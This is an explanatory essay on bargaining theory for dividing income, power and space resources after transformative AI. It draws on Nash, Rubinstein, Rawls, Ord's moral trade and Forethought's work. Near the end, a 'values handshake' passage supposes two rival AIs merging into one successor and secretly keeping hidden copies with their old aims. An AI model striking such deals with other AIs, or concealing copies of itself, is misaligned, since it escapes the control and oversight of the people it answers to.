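# Bargaining over the future after transformative AI: who gets what, and which values give way

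## What would be bargained over, and by whom?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable work, so that output no longer depends on human labour. If someone builds it, people with different interests and values will have to settle who controls the resulting wealth and power, and what to use it for. Economists and philosophers analyse that settlement as a bargain. They have no historical case to observe, so they work with models and arguments, and their conclusions depend heavily on what each author assumes.

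Authors define "transformative" AI differently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines it as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. The paper also quotes an older definition by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, which covers any AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI could meet Karnofsky's definition while most people still worked for a living. The bargaining problem would then be much milder, because the difficulty comes from losing wages as a way of sharing out income.

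### Why the question of ownership would reopen

Labour is an unusual asset because almost everyone has some and nobody can hoard it. As Growiec and colleagues point out, each person has exactly one brain. Capital is much more concentrated. They report US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for holdings of public shares on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Income is the least unequal of the three because most of it comes from wages, and the ability to work is spread widely. If wages disappeared, the distribution of income would start to look like the distribution of shares.

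*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models how far wages could fall behind. In the model, either a person or a computer can do any piece of work, and each piece takes a certain amount of compute (computing resources) to replicate. A worker is worth the compute she saves, which caps her wage. In the basic version of the model, this cap stays fixed while the stock of compute and total output keep growing. If H is the compute needed to replicate all human work and Q is the compute in machines, labour's share of income cannot exceed H/(Q + H) in the long run, and this fraction approaches zero as Q grows.

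Restrepo attaches rough magnitudes to this. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, the world's computers about 10²¹ on an estimate from 2023, and a speculative long-run ceiling for computers is 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the lower figure come to nearly 10²⁶, so on these numbers people still outweighed the machines in 2023 by a factor of tens of thousands. Labour's share need not collapse on the day AI can do every job, then; it could collapse some orders of magnitude later. (Brain operations are a crude stand-in for the cost of replicating a job, and more efficient software would bring the date forward.)

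Workers would not necessarily end up poorer than they are now. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least what they could make there. Total wages therefore cannot drop below their old level, though workers in particular occupations can lose. This result depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs, and it fails if the zone has to outbid data centres for land and energy.

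It needs competitive markets too. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise a chapter by Athey and Morton in which AI providers with monopoly power leave workers in AI-importing countries with fewer jobs and less purchasing power. The falling share looks sturdier than the rising wage. (Restrepo discloses a seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI developer.)

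Growiec and colleagues argue that the income would go instead to the owners of chips and robots. Software can be copied almost instantly onto existing hardware, but hardware takes time to build, and most of the income goes to the owners of the essential input that grows most slowly. Restrepo similarly names the owners of compute. A developer that has an excellent model but rents its chips may therefore have less to bargain with than it appears to.

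### The parties

Roughly, the parties and their assets are these:

| Party | What it controls | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and their shareholders | The models, the engineers, some of the chips; the choice of what to build and whom to sell it to | Legal permission, electricity, physical protection |
| Host governments, where the developers and data centres are | Law, taxes, licences, police and armed forces | The developers' skill and cooperation |
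| Other states | Their own markets and armed forces; in some cases chip factories, minerals or rival developers | Access to the best AI, or safety from it |
| Citizens | Votes where elections are free, savings, the capacity to protest and, for now, their labour | An income that does not come from work |
| Groups united by a moral view | Whatever their members own or vote with | Other people's consent on the few matters the group cares about most |

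The rows overlap because one person can belong to several of them. An engineer can be a shareholder, a voter in the host state and a committed utilitarian (someone who wants as much wellbeing in the world as possible), and have a different interest in the same deal in each role.

"Other states" also includes states in very unequal positions. A state with strong AI developers can race if talks fail, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches the United States and China agreeing to share some future resources while neither knows which would otherwise dominate. A state that only buys AI from abroad has less to withhold. In Growiec and colleagues' accounting, profits that go to foreign owners leave the domestic economy, as they would if autonomous AI systems kept them.

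Moral groups, the least familiar entry, have a separate row because they may want things that others would lose little by granting. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of digital minds: if most people hardly care how such minds are treated, a minority that does care could secure better treatment for them while giving up little in return.

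### What there is to divide

Income is the easiest thing to bargain over because it can be split in any proportion and nearly everyone has a use for money. Owning AI and computing power differs from receiving an income, even when it pays the same amount. Growiec and colleagues survey policies of both kinds, including universal basic income, which the state pays out, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets. A later government can stop a payment by changing a budget, but taking back property is usually harder. An owner may also get a say in what the AI does.

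Political control is harder to split. Agrawal and colleagues describe a chapter by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on why it might also become more valuable. Economists have long held that markets beat central planners because knowledge is spread across millions of people, but an AI that could extract and process that knowledge might reverse the advantage. If it did, whoever controlled the AI would control an effective central planner. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list decision-making power as a separate open problem, alongside income distribution and relations between national economies.

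The resources in space would dwarf everything on Earth, and that changes which deals are possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines a society where most people want a pleasant, recognisable future and a small group wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, so each gets almost everything it wanted. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends working on the governance of space before anyone settles it, as well as on rights for AI systems and ways to slow an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

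Rules on permitted activities can't be divided up the way galaxies can, because a ban applies to everyone under it. Forethought points out that a majority could ban something it barely cares about but a minority values highly. The pace of development is even harder to divide. A country cannot have a slow transition while its rival has a fast one, so a party that wants more time has to persuade the others to slow down too, perhaps by giving up some income or territory in return. Most realistic deals would combine several of these stakes.

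### Bargaining, fallbacks and surplus

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used "bargaining" for any situation in which one party's ability to get what it wants depends to an important degree on what another party decides. His examples range from tariff talks and out-of-court settlements to taking the right of way from a taxi. The parties don't even have to speak, since an army can bargain by occupying or evacuating a piece of ground. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes bargaining as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, and adds the examples of algorithmic trading, diplomacy between national AI projects and negotiations over norms for settling space. Treaties, market prices and lawsuits all count as bargaining, and so do votes, because a faction without a majority has to offer others something to get one.

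A party with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, can take what it wants without bargaining.

A house sale illustrates the remaining terms. In an example of Schelling's, the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the seller would rather keep it than take less than $16,000. If they fail to agree, the buyer keeps his money and the seller keeps the house. This outcome is their *disagreement point*, or *fallback*. A sale creates $4,000 more value than the fallback, and this gain is the *surplus*. A sale at any price between $16,000 and $20,000 is a *Pareto improvement* on no sale, meaning it makes at least one party better off in its own judgment and neither worse off. Raising the price from $17,000 to $19,000 is not a Pareto improvement, because the buyer loses what the seller gains.

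If a second buyer offers $18,500, the seller's fallback rises to that amount. The surplus from selling to the first buyer shrinks to $1,500, and that buyer can no longer hope for a price of $17,000. The surplus can also grow. If the seller owns a piano that she would pay $200 to have removed and the buyer would pay $800 to have, leaving it in the house adds $1,000 to the surplus, whatever the price. Schelling calls the search for such joint gains the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining and the fight over the price the "distributional" aspect.

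Bargains over the future differ from the house sale in two ways. If two states fail to agree, the result could be an arms race or a war, whereas a buyer and seller who fail to agree keep what they had. Someone with strong moral views may also care very much what others do with their share of the future, while the seller does not care how the buyer uses the house.

### What a thousandfold fortune would buy

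How much a party wants from a deal depends on how much it values extra resources. A person whose wealth rose from $100,000 to $100 million would probably start with a better house, shorter working hours and care for her parents, and still have plenty of money left after buying everything of this kind she wanted.

If that was all she wanted, her preferences are *satiable*, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. If she wants to bring about as many happy lives as possible, at a constant cost per life, her preferences are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. *Logarithmic* preferences lie between the two. Every doubling is worth the same, so the rise to $100 million, which is about ten doublings, is worth as much as a further rise to $100 billion.

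| Wealth | Linear (multiples of the starting value) | Logarithmic (doublings gained) | Satiable (share of all she could want) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| $100 million | 1,000 | about 10 | 99.9% |
| $100 billion | 1,000,000 | about 20 | 99.9999% |

The last column uses the formula w/(w + $100,000), where w is wealth, but many other formulas have the same shape. If she had to give back half of the $100 million, the linear version of her would lose half of everything she values, the logarithmic version would lose one doubling out of ten, and the satiable version would lose about a tenth of a percentage point.

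People have several kinds of preference at once. Forethought expects that decision-makers after transformative AI could be millions or even billions of times richer than today's, and that most resources would therefore go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied as spending rises. Forethought warns that those wants may not be altruistic. A person might want ever more blissful copies of herself, galaxies as collector's items, or shrines to her own image.

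Present-day billionaires offer some evidence, though Forethought says it is weak. On Forethought's figures, they own about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. They reinvest much of what they don't give away, and the figures don't show what they ultimately want that money for.

### The deal they would strike and the deal that would be good

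Schelling's buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. With the forfeit added, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, so she gives in. A theory of bargaining can predict the price of $16,000, but the bet has no bearing on whether that price is fair.

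The same gap appears in the literature on AI. Predicting a deal requires knowing how much power the parties have and what each would get without a deal, and Forethought stresses how sensitive the outcome is to both. People who want to judge the deal need a standard, such as equal shares, total wellbeing or respect for rights, and they disagree about which to use. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future also requires a just or legitimate process for reaching it. Growiec and colleagues only predict what each policy would do to inequality and decline to say how much inequality is too much. Forethought mostly asks how good the result would be on the correct moral view, whichever view that is.

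A Pareto improvement is a low bar for a deal, though self-interested parties have reason to agree to one and none of them ends up worse off. A deal that gives one company nearly everything qualifies if everyone else ends up a penny better off than they would be without it. The test also covers only those who are counted as parties. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, by Forethought's estimate, in trades that benefit the farmer, the shop and the customer. Chickens cannot organise or strike, and Forethought adds that designers could one day build digital minds that never complain about how people treat them.

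## How does bargaining theory predict the shares?

In Schelling's house sale, the fallbacks limit the price to a range but don't settle it, and the same is true of a deal over the output of transformative AI. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a point in that range. The rules often give similar results when the parties have the same fallbacks, but they differ on what should count as a fallback.

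### Nash's solution

The best-known rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He also considered only cases where neither can affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent, which excludes sabotage and blackmail.

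Nash measured what each person gets by its utility, a number for how much she wants it. If she is indifferent between a sure thing and a coin toss between two prizes, the sure thing's utility is halfway between the utilities of the prizes. Her utilities therefore also reflect her attitude to risk.

He did not model the haggling. He looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal when another deal would be better for both.
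- Symmetry: if the parties are in mirror-image positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units in which one person's utility is measured does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it.

Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the deal that maximises

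(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that a deal gives the two parties and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of their fallbacks. This is the *Nash bargaining solution*.

We can prove this by taking the deal with the largest product of gains and rescaling the utilities so that it gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can give the two a combined gain above 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. The parties must choose (1, 1) from the larger set because of efficiency and symmetry, and by independence they must also choose it from the original set.

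Nash illustrates the rule with Bill and Jack, who have no money and swap possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. His gain is 12 and Jack's is 5, so the product is 60. Nash sets no common scale for their utilities, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better than Jack. When the parties can pay each other in money, and each values every additional dollar equally, the rule gives both the same profit in dollars.

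### A developer and the public

Suppose an AI developer and the public have to divide 100 units of income. Without a deal, the developer gets 40 and the public gets 10, so a deal creates a surplus of 50. If both have linear preferences, each receives its fallback plus half the surplus, which gives the developer 65 and the public 35. The product of their gains is 25 × 25 = 625, compared with 30 × 20 = 600 for a 70–30 split.

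Now suppose the public's utility is logarithmic. The parties then maximise (60 − x) × ln(x/10), where x is the public's share, and the public gets about 29.

The public loses 6 units because it has become more afraid that the talks will fail. Suppose the developer is demanding 71 and the public is holding out for 35. The developer could give in and gain 25 over its fallback, or insist and gain 31 if the public gives in. Insisting is worth it as long as the chance of ruining the talks is below 19%. The public would tolerate a chance of only 15%, because rising from 29 to 35 matters much less to it than falling from 29 to 10. The side that can bear less risk has more reason to concede. People who badly need a basic income and care less about anything beyond it are in this position.

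With linear preferences, a party gets half a unit less in the deal for each unit of fallback it loses, and the other party gets that half unit. If the public's fallback drops from 10 to 1, for instance because strikes lose their force once machines do the work, the surplus rises from 50 to 59. The public gets its fallback of 1 plus half the surplus, 29.5, so it ends up with 30.5 instead of 35.

The two changes are worse together. A public with logarithmic utility and a fallback of 1 gets only about 16.

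| The public's preferences | The public's fallback | Developer gets | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | 71 | 29 |
| Linear | 1 | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 84 | 16 |

The developer has linear preferences and a fallback of 40 in every row. If its utility were logarithmic too, with the original fallbacks, the public would get about 32, still below 35, because the public has the lower fallback and would be hurt more by returning to it.

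### Patience as power

In a second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) reached a solution both from conditions like these and from a model of the negotiation itself. Economists now mostly use a model of negotiation that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. One party proposes a split. The other accepts or, after a delay, makes a counter-offer, and they alternate until someone accepts. Delay makes both parties worse off because they would rather have their money sooner.

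If each round of delay makes the surplus of 50 worth 10% less to both parties, the one who proposes first gets 26.3 units and the other gets 23.7. The second party accepts because if it refused, it would get 26.3 as the proposer in the next round, which the delay would make worth only 23.7. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first shrinks and the split approaches 25–25.

Unequal patience has a larger effect. If each round of delay reduces the value of the 50 units by 10% for the developer and 20% for the public, and the developer proposes first, the developer gets about 36 of them. Adding each side's fallback brings the final split to about 76 for the developer and 24 for the public. A developer with plenty of cash can presumably wait longer than citizens who have lost their wages, though a developer in a close race with a rival may be less able to wait than they are.

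Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this model to Nash's. They studied two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that talks collapse. As either reason becomes very weak, the outcome approaches the Nash solution if the modeller picks the right disagreement point.

The right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. If they fear that talks will collapse, it is what each would get after a collapse. If they are only impatient, it is what each gets while the dispute goes on. In the example, suppose the parties are equally patient and earn nothing until they agree, but either could walk away for good, which would leave the developer with 40 and the public with 10. They would split the 100 equally, because the developer can't credibly threaten to leave with 40 when it is being offered 50. The option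 to leave would change the split only if it were worth more than 50 to the developer, which would then get just enough to make it stay.

So the same 40 and 10 can lead to a share of 35 or 50 for the public, depending on whether the AI system keeps earning money while the politicians argue. If it does, the developer's earnings during the dispute count in full.

These models also predict that rational parties settle at once, which is hard to reconcile with long strikes. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties choose how to act towards each other while they disagree. If both are patient enough, many outcomes then become possible, including some with long delays, even though both parties are rational and know everything relevant.

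### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Critics of Nash's solution most often question its independence of irrelevant alternatives condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace it with a condition called monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let a party get more than before at every level of gain for the other side, that party should not end up with less.

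Nash's rule can leave a party worse off even when the available deals improve for that party. Suppose A and B can choose among gains of (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or a lottery over them. Under Nash's rule they choose (75, 75), which has the largest product of gains, 5,625. A new option of (100, 70) then becomes available, so whatever A gets, B can now have at least as much as before. But the new option has a product of 7,000, so they choose it, and B's gain falls from 75 to 70.

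Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is what it would gain if the other got only its fallback. A and B would both rise from 75 to about 77.

In the 100-unit example, the largest possible gain is 50 units for either side, so with linear preferences the Kalai–Smorodinsky split is 65–35, the same as Nash's. If the public's preferences are logarithmic, it gets about 30 units instead of the 29 it gets under Nash. The two rules differ more if a law caps the developer's share at 65. With linear preferences, the cap doesn't change the Nash split, because the 65–35 deal is still allowed. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the cap lowers the developer's largest possible gain to 25, while the public's stays at 50. Each side then gets two-thirds of its largest possible gain, which leaves the developer with about 57 units and the public with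 43, about 8 more than the public would get without the cap.

Experiments give each theory some support. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, let people bargain freely and checked their agreements against the conditions. The data supported efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Scale invariance, which stops bargainers from comparing how much each of them takes home, is not among the supported conditions. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, in which the players differed in patience, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome, and that players tended to refuse unfair offers. Nobody knows whether governments and companies with trillions at stake would share that distaste for unfair offers.

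### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Income is easy to split, but some parties disagree about what the world should be like. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the Nash solution to two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitats. The winner imposes its values on the future. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so at even odds each expects 50 from the race.

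Both sides can do better than fighting because they don't care about the same animals equally. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They could keep some specimens of everything and add robot animals or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then have 60 for certain, compared with an average of 50 from fighting.

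To show how a theory would pick the exact deal, Tomasik assumes a formula for the best achievable combinations:

E = 100 − W²/100,

where E is the value to the ecologists and W the value to the welfarists. Neither side accepts less than it expects from fighting. At even odds, W can therefore lie anywhere from 50 to about 71, while E runs from 75 down to 50. The Nash solution on this curve is about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists.

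If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the fallbacks are 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists, and the Nash point moves to about 89 and 33. (Tomasik's table goes in steps of two and has 88 and 34.) The welfarists, though weaker, gain 13 points over their fallback, while the ecologists gain only 9. This is because the curve is shaped so that the ecologists lose little from their first concessions. They lose only 4 points when W rises from 0 to 20.

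If the trade-off were a straight line, E = 100 − W, there would be nothing to gain from a deal. Tomasik also describes a party that would rather gamble than split. It wants to build one gigantic happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe is then worth only a quarter as much to it as all of the matter, so it prefers a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare.

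Overconfidence is probably the more common obstacle. On Tomasik's curve, a deal acceptable to both sides exists if each puts its own chance of winning at 60%, even though they can't both be right. If each puts its chance at 65%, no such deal exists.

Tomasik accepts that compromises of this kind are weighted by power. A side's odds depend on its money, political support, technology and growth rate. He would not want the small movement against wild-animal suffering to settle early for too little, because he expects it to grow.

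### Three or more parties

Nash's formula extends easily to more than two parties by multiplying all their gains together, but it doesn't account for some of them leaving to make their own deal. Suppose three parties have fallbacks of zero and can divide 100 units only if all agree. The Nash solution gives each 33.3 units. If two of them could instead share 80 between themselves, they would not accept a combined 66.7.

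A deal is stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by breaking away. Game theorists call the set of stable deals the *core*. Here the core contains every split that gives the pair at least 80 in total, so the third party gets at most 20 and possibly nothing.

The core can be empty. Suppose any two of the three parties can control all 100 units by majority vote. If the three split the units equally, two of them can exclude the third and take 50 each. The excluded party can then offer one of the two 60 to switch sides, and whoever is left out can make a better offer still. For every deal, some pair could do better by making a different one, so the theory predicts no particular outcome.

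The core can also be very one-sided. Suppose a developer needs permission from one host state to operate, and two states are willing to give it. The core then contains only one deal, in which the developer gets all 100 units. If either state were getting even one unit, the developer and the other state could exclude that state and share the unit. The two states would have to negotiate together to avoid this.

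A different rule, the Shapley value, gives each party the average amount it adds across every possible order in which the parties could join. The developer gets two-thirds and each state gets a sixth. Tomasik notes that the Shapley value lies at the centre of the core in games where a party adds more the larger the group it joins. The Shapley value also requires utility that parties can transfer without loss, which the ecologists and welfarists do not have. For cases like theirs, he points to three competing proposals, but the theory does not determine which one people would use.

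Ray and Vohra (2024) combine Nash's formula with the threat to break away. The parties still maximise the product of their gains over their individual fallbacks, but the deal must give every subgroup at least what it could get by leaving. In the example with the pair that could take 80, the split with the highest product within that limit is 40, 40 and 20. If the pair could get only 60 by leaving, the threat would change nothing and each party would keep its third. A coalition's option to leave works much like the developer's option of walking away with 40, which mattered only if it was better than the offer.

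### Threat advantage and the veil of ignorance

The public's share fell when its fallback dropped from 10 to 1, although its members had done nothing to deserve less. Its share also fell when it needed a basic income more urgently. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, describes an opposing force: whoever has the larger share loses more if talks collapse, and so has less reason to be tough. In his model this leads two equally placed parties to an even split, but it does not help a party with a worse fallback.

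The philosopher John Rawls concluded that dividing things according to threat advantage is not just. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes his requirement that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time, by which Rawls meant wealth, political power and inborn talent. On this view, the 65–35 split is at best a forecast of what each side would get.

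Some philosophers answer that a morality has to offer everyone something, or the strong will have no reason to follow it. David Gauthier argued in 1986 that moral rules are the ones rational people would agree to by bargaining. For two parties, his bargaining rule gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but he excluded from each party's fallback whatever it had gained by making the other worse off. How much this exclusion helps the public would depend on how the developer got its 40 units.

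Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both replaced the bargain with a choice behind a *veil of ignorance*, where people choose rules for society without knowing who they will be in it. Because they could turn out to be anyone, they have no fallback to bargain from. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how people would choose behind the veil.

Harsanyi gave her an equal chance of being each person, and argued that she would pick whatever maximizes average utility. For now, we can treat the developer and the public as two people. If both have linear preferences on the same scale, every division of the 100 units has the same average utility, so she is indifferent between 65–35 and 100–0. If both have the same logarithmic utility, she picks 50–50. If only the public's utility is logarithmic, her choice depends on how much a unit of the developer's utility counts against a unit of the public's,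 a comparison that Nash's solution doesn't require.

Rawls denied that someone who doesn't know which position she will hold could assign probabilities to the possibilities, and thought she would protect herself against the worst one. She would therefore choose his *difference principle*. De Jasay (1996), a critic of Rawls, summarises it as an agreement among people who have set aside their initial advantages to even out inequalities except where these benefit the least favoured. If the total is fixed at 100 units, the developer and the public get 50 each. If an equal split would discourage the developer enough to reduce output to 80, each would get 40. Rawls would prefer giving the developer 55 to keep output at 100, because the public would then get 45.

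Harsanyi objected that always guarding against the worst case, however unlikely, is irrational, since someone who did so would never cross a road. Rawls replied that people choosing the basic rules of their society have only one chance and can't insure themselves against a terrible result.

The veil of ignorance applies to individuals, though, and the developer and the public are groups. If the developer has a thousand owners and the public has a million members, an equal share for each person gives the public 99.9 of the 100 units. Rawls would choose that division if it did not reduce output, and so would Harsanyi if everyone had the same logarithmic utility. A developer that can keep 40 units without a deal would refuse that division unless someone could compel it to accept.

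## Can groups with different values each get most of what they want?

The developer and the public both wanted income, so one could gain only by taking from the other. But groups with different moral views often want different things, and a deal can then give each group far more than half of what it wants.

### Vegetarians, donors and voters

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to such charities. He eats meat because he finds it convenient and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will become a vegetarian.

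Paul gives up a small pleasure, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria pays that money and roughly doubles what she achieves for animals. This is a *moral trade*, an exchange that parties with different moral views each think makes the world better. (Ord's own definition is a little wider. It covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible, so it would also include Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat, even if the stranger only wanted the money.)

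People can make such trades even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for it. The two donations would roughly cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, an aid charity, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000 instead. The deal can make sense even if each believes their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other side's. Each would then think the original plan helped their side as much as an unopposed $500 donation, so they should still make the swap if they think a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

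A trade needs at least one option that both parties prefer to what would happen anyway, and sometimes they have to create one. Suppose two people spend Sunday on separate charitable projects, and each values this at 10. If they worked together on one project, its owner would value the result at 18 and the other person at 9, so whoever had to switch would refuse. But tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 13.5 on average to each. Ord also suggests taking turns, if the choice will come up again, or having the person whose project they choose redirect some of her donations to the other's favourite charity.

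Some moral views restrict what their holders can trade. A person who thinks lying is always wrong can't agree to lie, whatever she gets in return. She may still be a good trading partner, because she will keep her promises. Someone who judges acts only by their results may be harder to trust, because she might conclude that she ought to break a deal if nobody would ever find out.

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria can't watch every meal Paul eats. Friends might take each other's word, and strangers could show each other receipts or put down deposits they lose if they cheat. Victoria would find it harder to know what Paul would have done without the deal. If he was about to give up meat anyway, she is paying for nothing. Ord calls this the problem of *counterfactual trust*. A contract doesn't help, because a court could find out what Paul ate but not what he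 would have eaten, and Paul may not know either. Someone might even start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

Real markets for moral trade have been small. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people posted offers on vote-swapping websites. A supporter of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might change the result without reducing Nader's share of the national vote, which had to reach 5% for him to qualify for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled such swaps legal. In 2012 the website Repledge offered to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade, probably because of unresolved legal questions. Ord thinks the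 potential gains from moral trade are large but doubts they could match those from ordinary trade.

### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought is more optimistic about trade after transformative AI. It compares a group with unusual values to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could buy most of them even if he owned only a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money.

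The galaxy division, in which the majority keeps the Milky Way and a small group of utilitarians takes the rest, works in a similar way. Suppose there are a billion reachable galaxies and the utilitarians start with a 1% stake in each. They trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of every other galaxy. The majority then has all of the Milky Way, the only galaxy it had a use for, and the utilitarians' holdings rise from the equivalent of ten million galaxies to almost a billion. Both groups end up close to the best future they could want, even though the majority started with 99 times as much.

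This result depends on the majority having satiable preferences. If a few per cent of its members wanted galaxies for monuments or for copies of themselves, those members would not give them up for so little in return. Forethought points out that timing could matter for the same reason. People who bargain today might get most of what they want from a limited amount of resources, but once they were rich and already had those things, their remaining wants would be much harder to satisfy.

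Groups could also trade because they value different kinds of resources. Some might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from a star, and others might want to preserve the most beautiful parts of space.

Groups can also gain from trade when one is more patient than the other. Suppose one group thinks a resource it receives in a century is worth half as much as the same resource today, and another group doesn't mind waiting. The impatient group can offer 1.5 units in a century for 1 unit now. It values those future units the same as 0.75 units today, so it gains from the trade, and the patient group ends up with 50% more than it gave.

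So do differences in attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose the chance is one half. A group with linear preferences would give up 40 nearby star systems for a claim to 100 in that galaxy, since on average it would get 50. A group that mainly wants to be certain of having a home would be glad to take the 40. (One common reason for trade could become less important. Investors often buy and sell because they expect different things to happen, and with superintelligent advice they might disagree less.)

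Finally, two groups can sometimes use the same resources for both their purposes. If one group only values pleasure and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. This society would be a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more value systems. Neither group would have to care about the other's goal, but the society must need only slightly more resources than one designed for pleasure alone or wisdom alone.

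### Merging instead of dividing

Two rivals could also merge their aims. In the standard example, an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would use up resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. If both AIs agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning, they could replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both aims in a ratio of 60 to 40. People who write about superintelligence call this a *values handshake*.

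The meaning of "60 to 40" makes a large difference. Suppose the successor maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and a given lump of matter makes as many of one as of the other. It would then make only paperclips, because every paperclip adds more to the total. The thumbtack AI would have signed away everything. If the successor instead maximises

paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4,

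which is Nash's formula with unequal weights and fallbacks of zero, it divides the matter 60–40.

When all matter is equally useful for both purposes, the rivals could get the same result by dividing territory as by merging. When some matter is better suited to one purpose than the other, merging can do better than a simple division. Suppose fifty star systems can each produce 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and another fifty can each produce 1 unit of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. If the rivals divide both kinds of system 60–40, the first makes 90 units of paperclips and the second makes 60 of thumbtacks. A merged successor using the formula above would use each system for the product it makes best, and so make 100 units of each.

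Two separate AIs could also reach 100 units each by swapping star systems. Merging would save them from negotiating those swaps and let them act together when dealing with any third party. But each would have to be sure that the other had replaced itself and had not hidden a copy with the old aims. They would also have to agree on the odds of winning. When the ecologists and animal welfarists were both too confident of winning, no deal was acceptable to both.

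### Where the gains run out

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains why hybrid goods offer limited gains to parties with linear preferences. Suppose two people control one galaxy each. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom, and neither sees any value in what the other would build alone. Without a deal, each gets one galaxy's worth of what she wants. If they find a hybrid, a type of society that is 99.999% as good as the ideal on both views, and build it in both galaxies, each gets almost two galaxies' worth. No deal could give either of them more than two. A hundred equal parties could each gain almost a hundredfold only if a hybrid were nearly ideal on all hundred views, and Forethought doubts that one would usually exist.

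Many hybrids would not be worth building. If each person considers the free and happy society only 40% as good as her ideal, building it in both galaxies gives her only 80% of the value she would get by building her ideal in her own galaxy.

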